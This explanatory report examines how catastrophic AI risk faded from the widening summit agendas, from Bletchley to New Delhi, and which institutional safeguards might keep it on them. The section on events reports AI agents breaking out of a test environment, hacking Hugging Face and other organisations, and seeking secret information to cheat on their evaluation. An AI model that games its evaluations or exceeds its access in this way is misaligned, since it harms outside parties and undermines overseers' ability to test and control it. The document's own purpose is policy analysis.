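# Institutional safeguards that keep catastrophic risk on broadened AI agendas

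## What happened to catastrophic risk as AI summits took on more subjects?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) with technology companies and researchers, and usually sign a joint declaration. The British government held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva will host the fifth in June 2027. Later hosts added jobs, energy, investment and poorer countries' access to computing power to the agenda. The Paris and New Delhi declarations give far less space to the dangers that prompted the first summit than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations do.

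*General-purpose AI* means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm. The two main routes to it are mass-casualty misuse, such as a group building a biological weapon with a model's help, and *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

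*Dilution* is a subject's loss of attention, resources or force as others join the same agenda, whatever the motive. A smaller share of attention may be justified if the new subjects deserve the room, and total attention can also grow. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Goldberg that three countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in 2017, close to 50 in 2025 and 135 in 2026. A modest share of the 2026 debate could therefore be larger than the entire 2017 debate.

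The summit series is a good test case because no subject is guaranteed a place on its agenda. It has no charter or *scope clause* (the part of a mandate that says what a body may and may not cover), and each host sets its own agenda. The Bletchley signatories resolved to cooperate through "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host kept the name.

### Four declarations and a plan

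The final texts of all four summits are public. The UK government published the Bletchley text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Australian Department of Industry published the Seoul text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs published the Paris and New Delhi statements, respectively, with their signatories. NDTV reported the plans for Geneva in *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.

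| Summit and host | Signatories or endorsers | Main themes | Wording on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023; UK | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Safety of frontier AI, shared evidence, national risk policies | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024; South Korea and UK | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or "evade human oversight" |
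| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025; France | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Access, innovation, work, energy, international governance | None; the nearest is "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026; India | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Skills, access, trust, energy efficiency, science, shared resources, growth | None; the nearest is "potential security aspects" |
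| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027; Switzerland | – | Prosperity for all; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | No text yet |

The documents from the 2023 Bletchley summit covered many subjects. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The signatories of the summit's declaration also wrote about food security and biodiversity, called bias, fairness and privacy "critically important", and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity. But they gave frontier AI its own paragraph, in which they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and its own two-point agenda, which covered shared scientific evidence about the risks and national policies to match. The government told the UK Parliament that, around the time of the summit,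 it also launched a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The Seoul summit suggests that widening an agenda does not by itself weaken a subject. South Korea and the UK co-chaired the leaders' session, which was titled "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" in the programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and a day later the ministers gave each goal its own chapter. The safety chapter was the longest, and in it the ministers described the dangers more exactly than the Bletchley signatories had. They named chemical and biological weapons and listed ways a system might escape oversight, including deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. They planned to identify *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which a developer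 or regulator must act, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. A group of companies also made safety commitments at Seoul. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

The Paris signatories put forward no thresholds and did not mention the Seoul ministers' plan for them. They set out six priorities, in which "safe" is one of seven adjectives for the kind of AI they wanted. Their concrete results were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on the job market. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risks" occurs once in their statement. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit* that the meeting sidelined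 discussion of AI risks.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit declaration. Neither government had given its reasons when Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) appeared on the summit's last day. The list of signatories later grew to 61 countries, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*.

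The New Delhi endorsers went further in the same direction. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in their declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". That could cover terrorists who misuse a model, or it could mean only that companies should protect their software from hackers. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), critics found the text too generic to protect the public. Dawn counted 86 countries, and the list has since reached 90, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. A text acceptable to all five will tend to be mild, although the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed a text containing the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

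Switzerland's plan for the 2027 summit in Geneva falls somewhere between these models. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", the budget is about six million Swiss francs, and the government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups found the plan too modest and asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit and provide more resources, Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reported. They also wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. The government instead planned for Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to present Switzerland as a place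 for research and innovation with minimal regulation, according to the same German report.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician and one of the members behind the motion, later wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now recommends accepting it. He is an interested party, and accepting the motion would not in itself change the summit's programme. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), so whatever Geneva achieves will pass to a new host a year later.

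Safety again had its own summit, outside the series, when the UN and Barbados convened one in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Gill traced the decision to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

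Even here, the agenda broadened within a single day. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, and in their closing call the organisers urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described that call as a political appeal without firm funding.

### Why hosts widened the agenda

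Poorer countries had the clearest reason to want other subjects, because few of them had taken part in earlier talks. Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) signed at Bletchley, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres said that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Berliner Zeitung reported him saying that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI before. India was the first host from the Global South, and The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited it with having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development.

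Money also played a part. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the meeting ended with a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration. A host that wants to attract investors and company chiefs has little reason to focus the summit on what could go wrong. The trade association techUK noted that the tone at New Delhi had shifted from governance towards implementation and measurable outcomes.

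The UK, which hosted the first summit, had also shifted its focus. Before the New Delhi summit, in the government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), ministers promoted jobs and public services, along with British money for a computing hub in Cape Town and for AI in 40 African languages. These are respectable aims, but they meant that the country with the strongest claim to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda arrived promoting other things.

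A broad, weak text also suited the United States. American officials in New Delhi emphasised exports of chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Brookings took the US endorsement of the New Delhi declaration as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI. If that is right, the declaration's weakness helped make American support possible, and the crowded agenda does not fully explain why the text was weak.

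### Overdue, or a displacement?

Gill defended the wider agenda on safety grounds. He told Goldberg that discussion often concentrates on models from a few laboratories in the United States or China, but that risks "do not arise only at the frontier". They arise wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, and countries differ greatly in their capacity to assess and manage them. On this view, a government that cannot test a model or respond to a cyberattack leaves a gap in global protection, which money for skills and computing power helps to close. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, added that, in fairness, every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

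Those who think the original purpose was displaced can answer that another summit already covered development. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has run its AI for Good summit on health, education and disaster response since 2017, and the Geneva meeting will take place back to back with it. Governments had no comparable meeting on the dangers of frontier models before Bletchley. Similarly, Andrey argued in his column that states long ago built international arrangements for nuclear energy, for banks whose failure would bring down others, and for chemical and biological hazards, but have none for extreme risks from AI. He also thinks time is short, since AI systems now become more powerful in weeks and months.

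Whether new subjects displace catastrophic risk depends largely on whether they compete with it for the same limited resource. Nobody has shown that money for a computing hub in Cape Town comes out of a budget for testing frontier models. But a declaration or a ministers' session has limited room, and the host decides which subjects get it. The Seoul summit suggests that a subject can keep its place even there if it has its own chapter, with specific wording and a date for the next step. However, Seoul was only one meeting, the British were still in the chair, and China did not sign. The date was also missed, because the Seoul ministers could not oblige the French hosts to take up their unfinished work.

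A *safeguard*, or device, in this sense is a rule or body that keeps a subject on an agenda as the agenda widens. Governments, companies and scientists have tried or proposed several:

- scientific reports of fixed scope, in which experts assess only the risks of general-purpose AI;
- standing panels of scientists, who report to governments year after year, as the UN's panel on AI does;
- commitments that bind only the developers of frontier models, first as voluntary pledges and later as laws;
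- separate legal tracks, such as the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- technical institutes, where government staff test models and develop ways of measuring danger;
- red lines, by which states would prohibit certain AI behaviours or uses outright, whatever their benefits;
- small clubs of states that cooperate on frontier safety without waiting for everyone else.

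## How can a safeguard keep a subject on a widening agenda, and how can we test it?

A summit host can drop catastrophic risk without deciding to. The host builds the programme around investment or jobs, those topics fill the sessions, and nobody has the authority to object. A safeguard makes the subject harder to drop, or gives the decision to someone who doesn't want to drop it.

The usual threat to a subject's place on an agenda is fading interest rather than hostility. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a cycle in American public attention in which a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, causing alarm and enthusiasm, but stays prominent only briefly. Interest declines once people realise what significant progress would cost, and the problem fades from view still largely unresolved.

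Downs relied on his own perception, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in data. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the five areas where they could compare, organisational activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is rough, since in defence, for instance, the period before the peak runs from 1933 to 1939 and has 13 recorded changes. A reorganisation may also do nothing for the underlying problem. Still, the result suggests that a government that sets up bodies while the public is alarmed does not usually go back to where it started. A new body has a budget, staff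 and often clients, and the staff and clients have reason to defend it after press coverage fades.

A *commitment device* is an arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to be tempted, like a drinker who hands over the car keys on arriving at a party. Governments find this harder because they can usually repeal what they enact, so the strength of their commitment depends on how much time, embarrassment or agreement a repeal would involve.

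### Six mechanisms

A scope clause that is hard to change protects a subject from having to compete with new ones. If every member of a body must agree before its mandate changes, one government that cares about loss of control can stop the body from taking on copyright or jobs. Members can get around the clause by reinterpreting its words, for example by reading "safety" to include job security. The wording can also stay the same while circumstances change, which political scientists call *drift*. For example, a mandate confined to models on the market covers less of the danger each time a developer keeps a more capable model for internal use. Unanimity then works against the subject, because a single member can block the correction.

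A reserved budget or staff deals with the problem of a subject staying in the text but losing the people who work on it. However, the staff can stay while their work changes. Peters and Hogwood mention the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made a major change in its approach to environmental issues without significantly changing its structure. Environmentalists may have welcomed that, but work on a subject they care about can change in the same way. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that when the US Justice Department formed a Super Intelligence Task Force in October 2026, it folded in an AI task force announced in January, along with its staff and open matters. Checking only the headcount after such a merger would not show what the staff now do. A fixed sum also buys less if the cost of testing a model rises.

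Having a report written by people whom governments cannot overrule protects its content, because officials who negotiate a text line by line tend to remove whatever any one of them dislikes. Governments can still pick the authors, frame the question and decline to commission another report. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that the Trump administration formed in autumn 2026, chose a weaker arrangement. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it will commission its report on AI risk from the President's own science advisers. They may write a frank report, but they would be criticising the policy of the man they advise.

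A rule that covers fewer companies has fewer opponents. If it applies only to the handful that train the most capable models, a small software firm has no reason to lobby against it, and drafters can be specific because they know whom they are writing for. But the rule misses everyone else. A developer can avoid it by staying just below the size at which it applies, and Gill's point about risks away from the frontier fully applies.

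A duty to report on fixed dates is the most direct answer to the problem Downs described, because the report is due whether or not anyone is worried that month. Officials can still deliver it late or fill it with generalities. Much also depends on whether the duty recurs, since an annual report makes officials return to the question even in years when they would rather leave it alone. The Super Intelligence Force has a single deadline. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day window, closing around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

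Finally, a trigger requires someone to act, such as by notifying a regulator or withholding a model, when a stated event occurs or a threshold is crossed. This guards against reports that are welcomed but not used. Its weak point is the wording of the condition. American law already makes hacking a crime, but Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a specific intent to gain unauthorised access. In many of the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems, no human had asked them to, so a prosecutor could identify the victim and the developer and still have no crime to charge.

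### Four tests

A safeguard may keep a subject in a document in name only, so it needs more than one test. The four tests below are ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

| Test | Question | Evidence of a pass | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the mandate still cover the subject in specific words? | A revised text still names mass-casualty misuse and loss of control | Only a general phrase such as "trustworthy AI" remains |
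| Resources | Does the subject have the money, staff and meeting time that its work needs? | Protected posts and funds that keep pace with the cost of the work | Staff move to other subjects, or a flat budget pays for fewer tests |
| Output | Does the body deliver what it promised, on time and on the subject? | Reports or test results on the due date, with new findings | Late or thin reports, or reports mostly about something else |
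| Consequences | Did anyone decide differently because of the device? | A government or developer delays, changes or refuses something, and records tie the decision to the device | Decisions go the way they would have gone anyway |

A safeguard can pass some tests and fail others. The Seoul ministers' statement passes on scope because its wording on severe risks is specific, but it fails on output because the planned proposals for thresholds missed their deadline. A body can also do well on the first three tests while ministers ignore it.

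Consequences are the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the device. Minutes and correspondence help if they show officials citing a report before they acted. Comparing two governments that faced the same problem, only one of which had the device, helps more.

### Share and amount

The resources test can mislead if it measures only the subject's share of the agenda. Suppose a forum gives catastrophic risk 10 of its 20 sessions, then grows, and a few years later gives it 6 of 60. The subject's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 10, but its number of sessions has fallen by 40 per cent, a serious loss that still leaves more than half of them in place. If the founders had guaranteed a floor of 10 sessions, the subject would have lost no time at all, yet its share would still have dropped to about 17 per cent.

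Whether the number of sessions or their share of the agenda matters more depends on their purpose. Experts who need ten sessions to compare test results need ten whether the forum holds 20 or 60. Ministers who attend for a day and remember two or three messages are more likely to respond to the share. A floor on the number of sessions therefore protects technical work better than it protects political prominence.

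How many sessions the floor takes from other subjects depends on whether the forum grows. With 60 sessions, the floor of 10 takes only 4 from them, since they would otherwise have had 54. If the forum had stayed at 20 sessions, the new subjects would have shared 10, and a government that came to discuss access to computing power could reasonably ask why. A guaranteed half share would take up far more of the larger agenda, at 30 sessions out of 60.

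Polls on the environment once showed a similar split. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of them and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems but still supported environmental protection.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Many safeguards last only until their next renewal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a track must be renewed every year and has a 0.8 chance of renewal each time. Its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The subject will therefore probably lose its track within five years, even though the track looks fairly safe in any one year.

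A second track helps if it fails independently of the first. Each track has a 0.67 chance of failing at some point in the five years, so the chance that both fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45, and the chance that at least one survives is 0.55. If both depend on one sponsor and fail together, the chance of survival is 0.33, the same as for a single track, and the second track adds only expense. Real tracks often lie somewhere between these cases. Two bodies with different names may draw on the same ministry's budget, or lose their champions in the same election.

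Changing the renewal terms can do more than adding a track. One track with a 0.9 chance of renewal each year survives five years with probability 0.59, slightly higher than the probability that at least one of two independent tracks survives with a 0.8 chance each year. If a single track keeps the 0.8 chance but faces only one renewal in five years, its probability of surviving is 0.8. This assumes that a longer mandate is no harder to win, which may be optimistic, but the difference is a reason to give the length of a mandate as much attention as its wording. The calculation does not address whether a separate track is good policy.

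Even a popular law can have this problem. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that industry regards it as a pillar of collective defence. Congress gave it only a stopgap extension in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, and it was due to lapse in early December. Washington was preoccupied with AI agents that hack at the time.

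### Events as the rival explanation

A safeguard may pass all four tests and still deserve little credit, because an alarming event might have kept the subject on the agenda without it. Several such events happened in the summer of 2026.

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in July, while evaluating internal research models, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. According to the company's account in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the AI was trying to obtain secret information to cheat on the evaluation. Investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken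 into three organisations during tests. OpenAI and other companies made further disclosures, often weeks or months after the incidents and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the breakouts.

American politics responded quickly. In mid-September President Trump told a technology summit by phone that fears about AI were "all a hoax". On 29 September he issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and signed a voluntary accord with AI company chiefs. A day later a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. In November three House members, from both parties, outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require companies to publish and enforce safety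 frameworks (policies for assessing severe risks and acting on them) and would penalise violations. Gill traced the Barbados summit to incidents of the same kind. This activity is hard to attribute to any scope clause or reporting duty.

Events have less influence over what the resulting activity achieves. The Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and a month later the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting. The force's subject was already widening. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that two senators pressed its chairman about flaws in a common programming language, disruption to banking and data breaches at Japanese companies. The Justice Department's task force deals mainly with foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. An agent that attacks without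 instructions does not fit easily into that list, although one of the task force's leaders also promised to press companies over how their systems behave.

Timing offers one way to separate the two explanations. If a device kept its scope, staff and output from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July 2026, the Hugging Face attack cannot be the reason. Nor can the attack explain laws passed before it, such as SB 53, the frontier AI law California adopted in 2025, and the one New York's legislature passed that year.

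The other way is to compare places that the same event reached. European officials, who had a law in force, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before going public, as TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported on 31 July. The companies had a reason to be forthcoming, since the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were to begin on 2 August, a date the attack had not influenced. On 29 August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information, some about safety and security and others about copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

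In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, and formal investigations could follow in December or January, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The outcome is uncertain because the law has exemptions for research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judged the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warned that future incidents may not be.

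California also had a law, SB 53, but the state concluded that the hack fell below its reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on general law instead, citing public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI itself had asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training or evaluation, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. If legislators agree, the hack will have led the state to fix the gap in its law.

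The European and Californian cases together suggest that a safeguard matters most in the days after an event, when officials either have a power to use or must look for one. A safeguard can also keep attention on a danger that has not yet caused an event. The hearings and lawsuits of 2026 dealt overwhelmingly with hacking because hacking incidents had occurred. There had been no comparable incident with biological weapons, but the Super Intelligence Force covered them because its members had put biosecurity on the list of topics for their report.

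## Should catastrophic risk have its own track or be part of every AI policy?

*Ring-fencing* catastrophic risk means giving it a separate track, text, staff or budget that other subjects cannot draw on. The EU did this by giving safety its own chapter in its code of practice, and some governments did it by founding AI safety institutes. *Mainstreaming* catastrophic risk means making it part of every policy and body. For example, the health ministry would consider engineered pandemics and the energy ministry would consider attacks on the grid, with no special office for catastrophic risk.

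One argument for a separate track is that rare, severe and uncertain harms tend to get less attention than visible ones when the same people weigh them together. A minister can meet workers who have lost their jobs but not the victims of a pandemic that hasn't happened. The work also takes unusual expertise, and some of its results have to stay secret. Finally, if every department shares the responsibility, each can assume that another is dealing with it. If these claims hold, catastrophic risk needs staff who work on nothing else.

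Supporters of mainstreaming reply that other departments can ignore a small separate office and that a government short of money can close it. They add that catastrophic and everyday harms often have the same causes, and so the same remedies. An office concerned only with extreme dangers may also have few allies, and people with more pressing problems may ask who chose its priorities.

AI policy is too young to settle this, but aid agencies and environmental officials have tried both arrangements for decades.

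### Attention to rare harms

AI experts rank severe risks among their top concerns but disagree about which are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method to survey a panel of 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, counted as one risk, came first with 26.8 per cent, about twice the 12.5 per cent expected from random choices. Power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6 per cent each) followed. If a body with this membership set its agenda by vote, no risk would have a majority.

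*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm, and less likely to cause it, than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the two about equal in impact. Existential risk is the extreme end of catastrophic risk, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out.

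Hoes and Gilardi had set out to test a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Nature*'s editors raised it in 2023 when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as recounted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles such risks. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks. Others saw five about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

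The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, in points on the scale. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. The researchers adjusted the P values because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
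| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

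The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in most comparisons their worry about immediate harm did not fall. The exception was Study 2, where the rated impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. But it is the biggest change in the table, so a small distraction effect remains possible. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

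These results concern what people worry about, and a participant can give both kinds of harm the top score, but a minister who can pay for only 20 inspectors must divide them between testing models for help with biological weapons and checking hiring software for bias. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured the response to a handful of headlines, whereas a committee's priorities form over years. They tested whether catastrophic risk crowds out everyday harms, while at the Paris and New Delhi summits everyday subjects crowded out catastrophic risk.

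Attention to catastrophic risk could in principle distract institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of existential risk caused each supposed effect, and whether that effect would draw effort away from present harms. Investment in AI did grow, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harms. A government that protects funding for catastrophic risk can avoid playing down current harms by leaving the budgets for other harms unchanged.

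### Two attempts at gender equality

Development agencies have tried both arrangements for gender equality. From the 1970s, many, including the World Bank and the US agency USAID, set up offices for "women in development". After the 1995 UN conference in Beijing, nearly all adopted gender mainstreaming, which was supposed to make equality "everyone's business".

Risby and Todd (2011), in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality*, reviewed the results for the African Development Bank. They collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt specifically with gender across an agency or a theme. They left out agencies' reviews of their own work as not independent enough. They coded the findings for leadership, money and staff, procedures, and accountability.

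Evaluations of aid agencies' gender policies found *policy evaporation*, the field's term for a commitment made at headquarters that fades before it reaches the programmes. In 22 of the 26 evaluations, agencies used gender analysis, the basic tool of the policy, too little for it to shape their work. At Canada's aid agency, the analysis was missing from 23 per cent of projects and fell short of the agency's own policy in another 67 per cent, so only about one in ten complied. The World Bank included at least one measure on women or gender in 53 of 307 loans supporting policy reform, and such measures made up less than 1 per cent of all measures. Evaluators in Norway could not find the aid agency's action plan on gender in its archive.

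The causes were mundane. Staff had too many subjects to mainstream, each with its own toolkit, and evaluators recorded a common complaint: "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." When Britain's aid department dropped compulsory gender training in the late 1990s and moved the subject into its other courses, the training effectively stopped. The Asian Development Bank planned four posts for gender specialists but had only two between 2005 and 2008. None of the 26 evaluations found that staff saw gender as a true and consistent priority of top management.

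This strongly supports the claim that when everyone shares a responsibility, nobody carries it out. But the separate offices had fared badly too. USAID's office never had more than a million dollars a year for its programme, and it could urge other staff to act but could not give them money or technical help. Dutch aid officials wrote plans on women for each sector and country, but a 1991 evaluation found that embassies knew about these plans and did not use them. Women's projects tended to be isolated additions to ordinary ones, and managers moved on to other issues. So critics are also right that a separate unit is easy to sideline.

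The arrangement mattered less than whether anyone with authority and money supported it. Under the UN's principles, mainstreaming did not replace specialist units and might need extra funds, but many agencies cut their specialists or kept very few. The most encouraging case was Australia's aid agency, which made annual reviews of its gender plans compulsory, held managers responsible for results and went from one specialist to six. That is only one agency, however, and Risby and Todd caution against assuming that accountability systems are the solution, because evaluators found hardly any coherent ones to judge.

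The evidence has gaps because few agencies had measured changes in women's lives, so the evaluators mostly judged procedures. Minto, Mergaert and Bustelo argue that the European Commission's way of evaluating policy is ill-suited to gender mainstreaming because it favours quantified outcomes and does not follow them over time, so evaluators may miss slow gains. A later synthesis of UN evaluations, WFP's *Are we getting there*, found that government commitment and institutional readiness were key to enabling progress and that financing was a common barrier.

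Catastrophic risk would probably be harder to mainstream than gender equality, because ministries can't count the catastrophes they have prevented. Agencies were best at mainstreaming gender in education and health, where staff could see why it mattered and could count the girls in school.

### Environment and climate

EU law has long required officials to build environmental protection into other policies. *Environmental policy integration in the EU* (2022), from the European environmental think tank IEEP, reports that the EU's fifth environmental programme then singled out agriculture, transport, tourism, energy and industry. In 1994 the Commission reviewed progress and blamed "insufficient awareness of the need and a lack of willingness". Even a treaty duty, about the strongest scope clause a subject can have, did not make transport officials care about the environment.

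Jordan and Lenschow concluded in their review of the field, *Policy paper environmental policy integration*, that practice appeared to lag well behind these aspirations, though they noted that the evidence for this widely held view was fragmented. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. According to the chapter *Policy integration*, some look at how well officials coordinate, while others care only about the end result. In terms of the four tests, this is the difference between keeping the subject in the mandate and changing decisions.

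The EU's climate spending shows how mainstreaming, or spreading a goal across existing programmes, can go wrong. The EU promised to spend at least 20 per cent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission reported meeting that target with €216 billion. The European Court of Auditors, in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), estimated that this figure was at least €72 billion too high, which leaves at most €144 billion, or about 13 per cent of the budget. The biggest gap was in farming, according to Climate Home News' *European Commission overreported climate spending by €72 billion, auditors find*. Spending on AI safety could be overstated in the same way if departments could count any project with a security component towards a target. Still, mainstreaming may have moved money to climate action that a small climate fund could not have, though the audit does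 not show how much of the €144 billion the EU would have spent anyway.

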